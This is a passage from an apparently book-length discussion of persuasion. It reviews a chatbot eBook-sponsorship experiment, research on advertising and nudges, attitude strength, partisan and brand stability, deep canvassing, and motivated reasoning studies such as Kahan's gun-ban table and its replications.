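Overall, 36 percent of participants turned down the dollar and kept their book. The researchers wanted a fair number of people to make each choice, and they settled on $1 after nearly everyone in a pilot took $2. The exact share therefore isn't very meaningful, but most participants valued a book with an average price of $7.40 at less than a dollar.

Salvi and colleagues predicted that people who used the chatbots would keep their books more often than people who used the search page, but none of the differences between conditions was statistically reliable. When pooled, the three persuasion groups kept their books slightly more often than the two placement groups (about 38 percent against 32 percent), so a small increase is possible. But this comparison is weak evidence because the groups were pooled after the results were known, and two of the persuasion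 groups took part a few weeks later than the others.

Salvi and colleagues interpret the similar rates as a sign of "genuine conviction". They reason that if the chatbot had only pressured people into choosing a book, they would have given it up as soon as somebody offered them money. Since they kept it as often as people who had chosen without a sales pitch, they must have wanted it about as much. This is a reasonable argument against one possibility, that the chatbot pushed people into books they didn't like.

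A change in which book readers choose doesn't show that the chatbot made them want a book more. Suppose one reader values each of five detective novels at 80 cents, and another values each at $1.50. If both can exchange their chosen book for a dollar, the first will take the dollar and the second will keep the book, whichever novel they picked. The chatbot could change both readers' choices without affecting how much either wants a detective novel, and the share of readers keeping their book would stay the same.

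The survey answers fit this interpretation. Participants in every condition were about equally confident that their book suited them. They also said they were likely to read it within a month, with average ratings between 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5. Most then preferred the dollar, which is a reason to be cautious about self-reported enthusiasm.

The shares in the table cover everyone in a condition, including the 39 percent in the persuasion condition who chose a book that wasn't sponsored. Including everyone is the right way to compare randomly assigned groups, but it means we can't use the shares to determine how people felt about the result if the chatbot changed their choice.

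Finally, the researchers told participants which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and let them decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion conditions, by 3 points with the neutral chatbot and by a negligible amount on the search page. In the ordinary persuasion condition, 26 of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book now took the money, while 5 switched the other way. Salvi and colleagues attribute the drop to resentment at being manipulated. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so the full explanation seems to have bothered them in a way the labels hadn't.

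Most people who had kept their book still kept it, which Salvi and colleagues count as further evidence of conviction. Participants may also have kept it because it was still a good enough detective novel. For the comparison with the gun-control voter, the experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect choices among substitutes on a large scale, but it provides little evidence that a chatbot can create a desire. Participants also spent none of their own money, so the effect on paid purchases could be smaller.

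### How little sales respond to ordinary advertising

Outside the laboratory, advertising usually has much smaller effects. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 brands of packaged consumer goods. The median elasticity, the percentage change in current and future sales after a 1 percent increase in advertising, was 0.014, and the mean was 0.023. At the median, a brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1 percent more. Two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

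Such numbers are hard to get right because companies advertise most where and when they expect to sell a lot. Shapiro and colleagues dealt with this by using quirks in how companies buy airtime. Advertisers buy most of it far in advance, and the rest is available only in some cities and weeks, or comes cheaply in a bundle with slots they wanted. After adjusting for local, seasonal and national patterns in demand, the researchers treated the remaining differences in advertising as close to random. That assumption would fail if advertisers could predict short-lived local changes in demand, so they also compared neighbouring counties that received different amounts of advertising because they lay on opposite sides of a television market boundary.

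Earlier reviews of published research had put the average elasticity above 0.15. Experiments in the 1980s that randomly varied the commercials households saw found an average of 0.05 for established products, much closer to the newer figure. Shapiro and colleagues suspect that the published average was too high partly because of publication bias, since studies that find an effect are more likely to appear in journals.

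Online advertising can disappoint too. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) ran large experiments in which eBay stopped buying search-engine ads for some searches and in some regions. Ads on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. Other search ads did influence new and infrequent customers, but most of the money was spent on frequent customers who would have bought anyway.

There is a similar dispute about publication bias in research on nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. Examples are making one option the default or putting fruit at the front of a canteen. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is quite large for such cheap changes. A reply, *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier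 and colleagues, 2022), reanalysed the data and found a corrected average of 0.04. The data were compatible with no average effect.

The gap between those figures shows how much the result depends on the correction, which has to estimate what unpublished studies would have found. Maier and colleagues also accepted that some nudges might work, because effects varied a lot between studies. An average across defaults, labels and reminders may not be a good guide to any one of them. The dispute is still a good reason to doubt that small changes in presentation reliably produce large changes in behaviour. The eBook experiment, whose researchers had registered their predictions in advance, adds to that doubt because placement had only a weak effect.

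The large effect of active persuasion in the same experiment doesn't mean that a chatbot is dozens of times more persuasive than a commercial. Everyone counted in the eBook figure was about to choose a book and had just talked with the persuader. A television commercial reaches many people who don't need the product, days before they might buy it, and other brands advertise to them too. Most of the brands that Shapiro and colleagues studied were also ones that shoppers could already know and have habits about. If a chatbot talked to a random sample of television viewers about detergent, its effect on sales would probably be small too.

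### Why a tiny effect can pay

An ad makes money if the profit on the extra sales is larger than the cost of showing it. Suppose an online ad costs $5 per thousand viewings and the seller makes a $10 profit on each sale. Two thousand viewings then cost $10, so the ad breaks even if it persuades one extra person in every 2,000 to buy, which raises the share of viewers who buy by 0.05 percentage points.

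The same calculation explains why a lot of advertising loses money. Suppose a brand has $200 million in yearly sales and a profit margin of 30 percent before advertising. If doubling its television advertising raises sales by 1 percent, the brand gains $2 million in sales and $600,000 in profit before paying for the extra airtime, which could easily cost more than $600,000. Shapiro and colleagues estimate that for more than 80 percent of their brands, a little more advertising in a given week cost more than it brought in. The whole schedule was more profitable than no advertising for only about a third of brands, although the estimates are uncertain and the true share could be higher.

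Companies may keep spending on advertising because managers worry about their careers if it proves unprofitable, or because they believe inflated estimates of its effect. Small effects are also hard to detect. If 0.5 percent of people buy without an ad, a seller who wants a good chance of detecting a rise to 0.55 percent needs an experiment with roughly 300,000 people in each group. A small company has to guess, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users can run such tests routinely, which is partly why training models on clicks is practical.

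A chatbot that is already talking to a shopper can add a few sentences of praise at almost no cost. If the eBook results held for paid sales, a publisher that earned $2 a copy would make about 78 cents more for every shopper the chatbot tried to persuade than it would with a plain search page. Nearly all of that gain would come from other publishers' sales, because the readers were going to choose a book anyway. If those publishers also paid for promotion, much of the gain would disappear, but the chatbot's operator could still collect a fee from each of them.

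## What makes an attitude strong

Presumably, few of the eBook readers had an opinion of a sponsored title before the chatbot described it. A shopper with a favourite brand already has an attitude, as does a voter with a view on guns. Some of these attitudes would change after a single good argument, and others last for life. This difference in strength doesn't closely match the division between shopping and politics, since many political opinions are weak and some brand preferences last for decades.

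### Four effects and seven properties

Petty, Siev and Briñol (2023), in *Attitude Strength*, review about three decades of research on why some attitudes matter more than others. They use Petty and Jon Krosnick's 1995 definition of a strong attitude as "durable and impactful". A durable attitude persists over time and resists attempts to change it. An impactful attitude influences how people think, such as which news reports they believe, and how they act.

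An attitude can last a long time without being resistant to change. A man who is never offered Portuguese wine may believe for thirty years that it is bad, then change his mind at the first glass. Erber, Hodges and Wilson, in *Attitude Strength, Attitude Stability, and the Effects of Analyzing Reasons*, cite a study of civil rights workers whose political attitudes changed little over 20 years. This is a more convincing case of strong attitudes, because these people must often have met others who disagreed with them.

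The definition describes what strong attitudes do and leaves open what makes them strong. Researchers have linked a number of measurable properties to strength, including these:

| Property | What it measures | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | How much the person cares about the attitude | Ask them |
| Certainty | How sure they are of it | Ask them |
| Knowledge | How much they know about the subject | Have them list what they know |
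| Accessibility | How quickly the attitude comes to mind | Time their answer |
| Extremity | How far the attitude is from neutral | Take the distance from the middle of the scale |
| Ambivalence | How mixed their reactions are | Count reactions for and against |
| Moral conviction | How far the attitude rests on ideas of right and wrong | Ask them |

Ambivalence usually goes with weaker attitudes, and the other six properties with stronger ones. The properties often occur together, but someone can know a great deal about a tax without caring whether it goes up, or be furious about it without knowing what it applies to. Researchers have tried several ways of grouping the properties into a few clusters, but none is generally accepted, so Petty and colleagues treat each property as distinct. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) go further and argue that "attitude strength" is only an umbrella term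 for several kinds of outcome, which have different causes and arise through different psychological processes.

Some experiments are hard to explain if all the properties reflect one underlying thing. Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker found that making people more certain of an attitude made them harder to persuade when the attitude was one-sided, but easier when it was ambivalent. Petty and colleagues propose that certainty magnifies whatever is already there, so an ambivalent person becomes surer that the question is difficult.

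People's beliefs about their own attitudes also affect how strong those attitudes are, even when the beliefs are inaccurate. Barden and Petty had students read strong arguments for a new university internet policy and then take a quiz on them, which was very easy for some students and very hard for others. They told everyone that the score showed how much they had thought about the message. Students who took the easy quiz believed they had thought more. They felt more certain of their attitude and were more willing to act on it, although everyone had read the same message. This suggests that part of the strength the elaboration likelihood model attributes to careful thinking may come from people's impression that they have thought carefully, which a persuader could create by flattery.

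The link between strength and behaviour has exceptions too. Siev, Petty and colleagues combined six online studies about Covid-19 that asked people how willing they were to do 20 things in support of their views, from wearing a mask to sacrificing their lives. People who were more certain of their views were more willing to do the moderate things but less willing to do the extreme ones, especially if they found Covid-19 threatening. The researchers suspect that extreme commitment can be a way of getting rid of doubt. However, the studies relied on questionnaire answers, and probably few people who said they would die for their views meant it literally.

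### Belief as a weighted average

Someone with a strong view can consider new evidence quite fairly and still change very little. We can see why by treating a person's new view as an average of the old view and the evidence, with more weight on whichever contains more information.

Suppose the voter who opposes stricter gun laws rates them at 20 out of 100, and a friend shows him evidence that would justify a rating of 80 on its own. If he gives his prior view and the evidence equal weight, he moves to 50. If he gives his prior view 19 times as much weight, he moves to (19 × 20 + 1 × 80) ÷ 20, which is 23. Two voters who start with the same rating and process the same evidence in the same way could therefore move by different amounts, one by 30 points and the other by 3.

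A weight of 19 to 1 may be reasonable. Over twenty years, the voter might have come across 19 pieces of evidence, each as informative as his friend's, that on average pointed to 20. One more piece shouldn't change his mind much. To bring him to 50, his friend would need 19 independent pieces of evidence pointing to 80, rather than one study repeated 19 times.

The small shift doesn't show that the voter is being rational either. Perhaps all 19 items came from the same radio host, so he should count them as closer to one. Or he may discount his friend's evidence because of the conclusion it supports, as people sometimes do to stay in line with their group. He would end up at about 23 in all of these cases, so we can't tell from the size of the shift which one applies. GPT-4's messages about immigration moved people by roughly this amount, which could reflect stubbornness, good sense or a mixture.

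The average also treats the attitude as an estimate of a fact. The voter's objection to government lists of gun owners doesn't depend on evidence about shootings, so his attitude might change less than calculated even if he accepts all of that evidence.

### Weak opinions on big political questions

The gun-control voter is unusual in having held a view for twenty years. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times between 1956 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 were on the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin.

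People's answers from 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 as well as their answers from 1958 did. If opinions had been drifting gradually, the 1958 answers should have predicted better. Converse proposed that some people had a fixed opinion, while the rest had no real opinion and answered more or less at random. Later writers call these random answers "nonattitudes".

Converse tested the idea on a question about whether government or private companies should handle things like housing and electric power. Under his model, anyone who changed sides between the first two interviews must have been answering at random, so their second and third answers should have a correlation of zero. (A correlation of 1 means that one answer predicts the other perfectly.) Everyone else either had a fixed opinion or had happened to guess the same side twice, and for this group the model predicted a correlation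 of 0.47. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. The model fitted other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group who had really changed their minds.

Philip Converse called the people with real opinions on a question its "issue public". For the question about private enterprise, this was less than 20 percent of the electorate. Different questions had different publics, so someone with firm views on race might have none on foreign aid. When people had brought up a subject without prompting, their opinions on it were nearly as stable as their party loyalties.

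Researchers have disputed Converse's interpretation ever since. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, analysed the same survey and rejected the conclusion that only 20 to 30 percent of people had true attitudes. Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions could make people with steady opinions give unsteady answers. In 2008 Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder showed that people look much more consistent when researchers average their answers to several questions on the same subject. Zaller and Feldman argued instead that people hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. A persuader could probably change such a person's answer just by reminding him of some of the considerations he already holds.

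Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, tested the first of these explanations. If vague questions are the problem, averaging several answers should make nearly everyone look stable. In their data, 475 Americans answered four questions about economic policy in 1972 and again in 1976. Averaging raised the correlation between the two years from 0.43 for a single question to 0.61 for all four. But the result depended heavily on whether people knew which presidential candidate was further to the left on each question. With averaging, the correlation was 0.88 among those who knew this for all four questions and 0.36 among those who knew it for none.

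Similar results from other American and British surveys led Freeder and colleagues to estimate that only about 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Their test is fairly strong evidence that question wording doesn't account for most of the instability. It is less clear why people who know the candidates' positions have more stable views. People who care about an issue may learn where the parties stand on it, or people who learn where their party stands may adopt its position.

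The political importance of an issue is therefore a bad guide to how hard opinions about it are to change. A voter without a settled view on foreign aid is in some ways more like the eBook reader than the gun-control voter, even though billions of dollars depend on the policy. A persuader might easily change that voter's answer, but it might have changed before the next survey anyway.

### Loyalty to parties and brands

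Party identification, a person's sense of being a Democrat or a Republican, is much more stable than most of these opinions. Converse noticed the contrast in the 1950s, and *Plus ça change…* (Converse and Markus, 1979) revisited it with a new survey from 1972 to 1976. The political scientists Donald Green, Bradley Palmquist and Eric Schickler later argued that partisanship resembles a social identity, such as religion, and that errors in surveys make it look more changeable than it is.

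Green and Platzman (2022), in *Partisan Stability During Turbulent Times*, checked whether party identification was still stable, using three surveys that followed Americans at various points between 2011 and 2020. Participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. In the largest survey, the correlation between answers about a year apart was 0.946, and after seven years it was still 0.863. No pair of interviews in any survey had a correlation below 0.818. Roughly half of the participants gave exactly the same answer every time. This stability held even though Donald Trump changed the Republican Party's platform considerably during this period and both parties spent a lot of money trying to win people over.

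Party identification may seem more stable than policy opinions partly because surveys ask about them differently. Surveys usually ask about party in two steps, with a label for every answer, whereas many policy questions offer a row of numbers with labels only at the ends. *The Impact of Verbal Labeling of Response Alternatives and Branching* examines how these formats affect the consistency of people's answers, and adds to doubts about whether party identification really persists better than policy attitudes. But Freeder and colleagues found that, even with ordinary policy questions, people who knew the candidates' positions had economic opinions about as stable as party identification, so format can't be the only factor.

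Small yearly changes in partisanship could add up over a lifetime. After correcting for survey error, Green and Platzman estimate that people's partisanship in one year accounts for 97.5 percent of the variation in partisanship a year later. If the same loss occurs every year, the figure falls to 90 percent after four years and 20 percent after 63, roughly the time between a man's first vote and his death. A person's party at 18 would then be a fairly weak predictor of their party at 81. But no representative survey has followed people for that long, and the projection assumes steady losses. The curve that Green and Platzman fitted to their surveys flattens over time, and extending it to 63 years gives about 76 percent.

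Brand preferences can also last for decades. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, studied Americans who had moved from one state to another. Someone who grew up where most people buy one brand of coffee, and moved to where most people buy another, sees the same shelves, prices and commercials as her new neighbours, so if she still buys differently, the reason is probably in her past. On average, migrants closed about 60 percent of the gap in purchases between the two places as soon as they moved. The other 40 percent took more than 20 years to shrink by half, and some of it was detectable after 50 years. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that such preferences explain 40 percent of the geographic variation in brands' market shares.

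This shows that the preferences persist, but persistence is only one part of strength. The migrant may buy her old coffee because it saves her having to choose, and she might happily switch if the shop ran out or a chatbot suggested something else. Her preference has survived ordinary advertising, which has little effect on sales. Partisans keep their loyalty through campaigns that attack it directly, so the two probably have less in common than the similar time spans suggest.

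### Detergent, phones, bonds, abortion and party

Nobody seems to have measured the strength of everyday attitudes to products and politics on a single scale, so any ranking involves some guesswork. For a typical American adult, the weakest of these five is probably the attitude to a local bond measure, a vote on whether a town may borrow money for something like a new school roof. Many voters first hear of it when they read the ballot, so they know little about it and have no established attitude to recall. A sentence from a neighbour could decide their vote. A builder who hopes to get the contract would have a stronger attitude.

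A shopper's choice of detergent is probably the next easiest to change. The habit may be decades old, but she doesn't care much about it, and the 13 seconds she spends at the shelf leave little time for defending it. Her choice of phone brand is harder to change, partly because she would have to replace apps and learn a new system. She might keep a phone she dislikes for years to avoid that trouble. If she is also proud of the brand and thinks of its users as her kind of people, her attachment is more like loyalty to a political party.

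Psychologists use attitudes toward abortion as a standard example of strong attitudes. Many people consider the issue important, feel certain of their position and hold it as a moral conviction. Petty and colleagues note that persuasion researchers have often avoided such topics because they expected people not to change their minds. Other people are ambivalent about abortion, and their attitudes toward it may be weaker than their attitudes toward phones. For most partisans, party identification is at least as strong as their attitude toward abortion, though someone who opposes abortion as a matter of conscience might well leave her party over it.

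### How strong attitudes change

Party leaders can change their supporters' views on policy faster than their supporters change parties. Freeder and colleagues describe one way this happens, in which people learn where their side stands on an issue and adopt that position. They may do so because they trust the party's judgement, or because that position is the first answer that comes to mind in a survey. This helps explain how Republicans could accept new positions under Trump while their party identification hardly moved. Many of the opinions that go with strong party loyalty are weak enough to replace. A leader's endorsement would probably have less effect on someone with a moral conviction about the issue.

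Party loyalty seems to depend a good deal on social ties. Green and Platzman think the stability they found shows the importance of the social divide between the parties, since changes in the parties' policies should have made people switch more often. If people belong to the party they associate with people like themselves, marriage, a new job or a move to another town could slowly change their loyalty, much as migrants come to buy the local coffee. This is difficult to test because people choose spouses and towns partly for reasons connected with their politics. A party's support can also change without many individuals switching. Part of the Republican gain among white southerners came from younger voters replacing older conservative Democrats who died.

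A persuader who isn't a leader or a spouse has to rely on messages, and some messages work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones. Luttrell and colleagues gave people either moral or practical arguments about subjects such as recycling. People with more moral conviction were influenced more by the moral arguments and less by the practical ones. Xu and Petty tested an approach that requires knowing less about the person. They gave people a message opposing their view on gun control, which either argued only one side or also acknowledged some good points on their own side. People with more moral conviction were less open to the one-sided message but more open to the two-sided one. The two-sided message lost its advantage when the point it acknowledged was weak.

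A friend who begins by admitting that registers can be abused may have more success with the gun-control voter than one who doesn't. But that research mainly measured openness, and a person can be open to an argument and remain opposed. Pressure can also have the opposite effect. Gollwitzer and colleagues found that people with firm moral views on abortion became more fanatical after reading that most others disagreed with them.

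The best-known attempt to change such attitudes outside the laboratory is deep canvassing, in which canvassers have long, non-judgmental conversations with voters and ask about their experiences. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested it in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people. The conversations lasted about 10 minutes, which is long for doorstep politics. Canvassers asked voters to explain their views and showed them a video with arguments from both sides. They then asked about a time when someone had judged the voter for being different, and encouraged the voter to relate that experience to transgender people's lives.

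The researchers first recruited 1,825 registered voters for what looked like an unrelated series of online surveys. They randomly assigned about half to a conversation about transgender people and the rest to one about recycling, and 501 people in the two groups came to the door. On a "feeling thermometer", a 0–100 scale of warmth towards a group, the deep canvassing raised ratings of transgender people by about 10 points compared with the recycling conversation. For comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The effect on acceptance lasted at least three months and appeared among both Democrats and Republicans.

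Support for the anti-discrimination law did not differ between the groups after three days or three weeks. At six weeks, when the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question, the canvassed group was 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3. An attack ad lowered support in both groups, but the canvassed group remained more supportive, by 0.40 points just after the ad and 0.30 points at three months. These last two differences were only just statistically significant.

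Broockman and Kalla added the definition because they suspected that many people didn't know the word. This is a reason for some caution about what the experiment shows. Attitudes towards transgender people in 2015 may have included deep dislike, but many voters probably knew little about the subject and had never had to defend a position on it, whereas the gun-control voter has had twenty years of practice at defending one.

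Later results were smaller or shorter-lived. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman reported three more field experiments, on attitudes toward unauthorized immigrants and transgender people, with effects of 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations. An effect of 0.08 is about 2.4 points on a question where answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. In the immigration experiment, an effect of that size lasted at least four months. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes*, a field experiment, found more support for jailing fewer people a week after the conversations, but the effects had limited durability after people heard a counter-message and after six months.

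Kalla and Broockman's immigration experiment also compared two versions of the conversation. Arguments alone had no detectable effect, but attitudes changed when canvassers used the same arguments and also exchanged personal stories with voters without judging them. GPT-4's motivational interviews were somewhat similar, in that they were meant to draw out people's own reasons, but they had no clear effect on immigration attitudes. This might be partly because a chatbot has no experiences of its own to share, but typing to a program in a paid survey also differs in many other ways from talking to a volunteer on the doorstep.

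## Motivated reasoning and the defence of identity

The gun-control voter's small shift from 20 to 23 could be a fair response to the evidence or a case of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion rather than an accurate one. The difference matters to a persuader because more evidence should eventually win over a fair reasoner but may only give a motivated one more to object to. Researchers have found the two hard to tell apart.

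### Accuracy goals and directional goals

The social psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the standard version of the idea in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes accuracy goals, where people want the correct answer, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. In an earlier experiment, Kunda had people read an article that linked caffeine to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced of the link than women who drank little, but coffee drinking made no such difference among men, who weren't at risk.

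Kunda thought that people with a directional goal try to build a case that would satisfy a neutral observer, and give up the conclusion if they can't. The coffee drinker can question how the researchers chose their patients, but she would find it much harder to dispute her own diagnosis. Directional and accuracy goals can operate at once. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) describe a trade-off between the benefit of keeping a valued belief and the benefit of being right.

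Researchers can also try to change people's reasoning goals. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, who encouraged some people to be accurate, gave others a directional prompt, and varied which party appeared to support an energy law. Party endorsements had less influence on people who were trying to be accurate.

The eBook shopper has a weak accuracy goal, since she would like a good book but won't suffer much from a dull one. She usually has no directional goal, because she doesn't need any particular title to be the best. A chatbot that praises one of six detective novels therefore doesn't threaten anything she wants to believe.

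### How people defend a view

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) studied how people with a directional goal behave. They gave American students arguments about gun control and affirmative action and asked them to be even-handed. In one task, the students chose which arguments to read after seeing only the source of each, such as a gun-rights group or a group that wanted stricter laws. The students tended to choose sources on their own side.

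In another task, all the students read a balanced set of arguments from both sides. They rated the arguments for their own view as stronger. They spent longer on the arguments against it and wrote down more objections to them, while mostly leaving the supporting arguments unchallenged. Afterwards, students who knew a lot about politics or started with strong views tended to hold more extreme attitudes than before.

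Getting the voter to think harder may therefore not persuade him, because most of his extra thoughts could be objections. The students' behaviour also has a more innocent explanation. A claim that contradicts what someone already knows is, as far as they can tell, more likely to be wrong, so it makes some sense to spend longer checking it.

### Why it might pay to be wrong

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) offer a reason why people would reason this way about politics in particular. The reason is identity-protective cognition, which is motivated reasoning that serves to keep a person's beliefs in line with those of a group they belong to. They argue for it by comparing what an ordinary person loses by being wrong with what that person loses by disagreeing with friends.

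Suppose the gun-control voter is wrong about background checks, that the wrong policy would cost him $10,000 over his lifetime, and that his vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. The expected cost to him of his mistake is a tenth of a cent. If he tells everyone at his shooting club that he now supports stricter laws, he could lose friends, and if he runs a gun shop, he could lose customers. Even a small risk of that matters far more to him than a tenth of a cent. On this argument, it makes sense for him individually to handle evidence in whatever way keeps him in agreement with the club. The results could be terrible if everyone does the same, but he can't prevent that by reading the evidence fairly on his own.

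If a razor buyer believes a false claim about nicks, she gets cut. The injury is small, but it gives her some reason to judge the claim accurately, and she has no reason to hold on to a false belief because her friends don't care which razor she uses. A product can acquire the same kind of social meaning as a political view, as pickup trucks and electric cars have in some places, but the owner still has to pay for repairs if the car breaks down.

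The argument has some gaps. The voter's friends react to what he says, so he could change his mind without telling them and keep his place at the club. Kahan and colleagues have to assume that most people find this pretence hard, or that they don't consciously choose what to believe. Some evidence suggests that people don't fully believe what they profess. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber (2015) found that small payments for correct answers greatly reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions. The calculation also leaves out altruism. A voter who cares about the other 300 million people the policy affects has much more reason to get it right, even with a one in ten million chance of making a difference.

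Kahan and colleagues also think identity-protective cognition is rare, because very few factual questions become symbols of group membership. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, and on subjects like that they generally form beliefs that fit the evidence.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan and colleagues tested the idea on 1,111 American adults in 2013. They gave each person a small table of made-up results and asked what it showed. Some people got a table of how many patients' rashes got better or worse with and without a new skin cream. Others got a table of how many cities had crime rise or fall with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The numbers were the same in both versions.

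Yu and Opfer (2024) later repeated the experiment, and they give the figures for one version of the gun problem in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*. Participants saw the two columns of counts and had to work out the percentages themselves.

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75 ÷ 298 = 25% |
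| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 21 ÷ 128 = 16% |

In the table, crime fell in 25 percent of the cities with a ban and 16 percent of those without one, so the cities with a ban did better. To see this, the reader has to add up each row, turn the counts into proportions and compare them. The raw counts are misleading because the table includes more than twice as many cities with a ban. Crime rose in 223 cities with a ban, the number that stands out. It fell in only 75 of the cities with a ban and rose in only 107 of those without one, so both comparisons suggest that bans go with rising crime.

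Kahan and colleagues swapped the headings "rose" and "fell" for half of the participants, which reversed the correct answer. The arithmetic stayed the same, but the shortcuts now made the ban look good, while the proportions made it look bad.

Most people (59 percent) got the problem wrong. Kahan and colleagues also measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, with a nine-question test. When the problem was about the skin cream, 75 percent of people in the top tenth for numeracy got it right, and politics made no meaningful difference. When it was about the gun ban, only 57 percent of the top tenth got it right.

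People were more likely to answer the gun-ban question correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Using a model fitted to the data, Kahan and colleagues estimated this advantage at 25 percentage points among less numerate people (three questions correct) and 45 points among more numerate people (seven correct). If people disagree about gun control because they can't follow the evidence, the gap should have been smaller among the more numerate.

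Kahan and colleagues explain this by suggesting that numerate people did the arithmetic when they disliked their first impression. On this account, a numerate Democrat who glances at the table above gets the impression that bans fail, dislikes it, checks the proportions and finds the right answer. If the headings are swapped, her first impression is that bans work, and she stops there. When the right answer favoured the ban, numerate liberal Democrats were 32 percentage points more likely to find it than less numerate ones. When it didn't, their advantage was 11 points, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

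These estimates are rough. The 20-point difference between the two gaps has a margin of error of 16 points either way. In a result nobody had predicted, a person of average politics and numeracy was about 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data linked bans to more crime than when they linked bans to less. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people of all political views expected a ban not to work. If so, people's existing beliefs affected their answers in a way that had little to do with party.

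### Attempts to repeat the result

The widely noticed claim that numerate people are more biased has mostly failed to replicate. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count ten independent teams that tested it. One, in Australia, found the effect, six didn't, and three had mixed results. Some of these attempts were easy to dispute. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, published a guest post questioning an early failed replication from a study mainly designed to test a way of reducing bias. Kahan and Peters also argued that small convenience samples couldn't settle the matter.

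Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers had confirmed would be representative enough. They kept Kahan's numbers and used five topics, including gun control, health care and immigration. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer suited their politics. Higher numeracy improved accuracy by practically the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the gap was 19 points in the less numerate half of the sample and 2 points in the more numerate half. This is the opposite of the original pattern, although the difference between the halves wasn't statistically significant.

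This is fairly strong evidence against the numeracy effect, because the sample was twice as large as the original and met the main objection to earlier attempts. It still supports the more basic idea that politics affects how people read data. Some other studies suggest that analytical people are less biased. In a Swedish experiment by Thérese Lind and colleagues, for example, analytical participants were less prone to motivated reasoning (Linköping University, 2019).

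Other replications raise doubts about how much of the remaining bias comes from identity. Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 Americans and found a numeracy effect when they sorted people by their existing beliefs about gun control and crime, but not when they sorted them by political identity. This may not be very reliable, since about half of the answers were right, roughly what guessing would produce. Maguire and colleagues gave 1,500 Americans similar tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine in October 2020, when the parties were deeply divided over the pandemic. Democrats and Republicans read the tables in much the same way. Another table, about symptoms, had two versions, one where the right conclusion was that a dry cough was more common with Covid-19 than with flu and one where that conclusion was wrong. On average across the two, 86 percent of people drew that conclusion.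 The question wasn't a partisan one, so people were probably relying on what they had heard.

Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tested whether making the problem easier would reduce the bias. Instead of the gun ban, they used a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for Islamic extremism, which they showed to each participant twice. Explaining the arithmetic before the second attempt reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. Someone determined to protect a belief could have found another reason to dismiss the table. It seems that many people had relied on their expectations because the calculation was too much trouble, and accepted the answer once they could see it.

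### Fair readers who look biased

In a 2019 review of research on climate change, Druckman and McGrath argued that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning would look the same if people were trying to be accurate but trusted different sources. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand have made the related criticism that researchers running experiments can randomly assign the evidence people see, but not their politics or the beliefs that go with them. A Republican who rejects a study that supports gun control may be protecting his identity, or he may have good reason to think the study is wrong, given everything else he has read.

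Fair-minded readers can disagree sharply about the quality of the same study. Suppose that half of all studies are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other half are so flawed that their results are no better than a coin toss. A new study finds that gun bans reduce crime, which a sceptic had given a 10 percent chance of being true. Out of 100 imaginary cases, bans work in 10, and a study would find that they do in 7.5 of those (all 5 with a sound study and half of the 5 with a flawed one). Bans don't work in the other 90, but half of the 45 flawed studies, or 22.5, would find that they do. Of the 30 cases with this finding, bans work in 7.5, or 25 percent, and the study is sound in only 5, or 17 percent.

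The sceptic should therefore raise his estimate from 10 to 25 percent and also conclude that the study is probably bad. By the same calculation, a reader who started at 90 percent should go up to 96 and give the study a 64 percent chance of being sound. Neither reader wants a particular answer, but both judge evidence more harshly when it contradicts them, as the students in Taber and Lodge's experiment did. Unlike in the earlier example of belief as a weighted average, the reader's prior view here affects how much the evidence seems to be worth.

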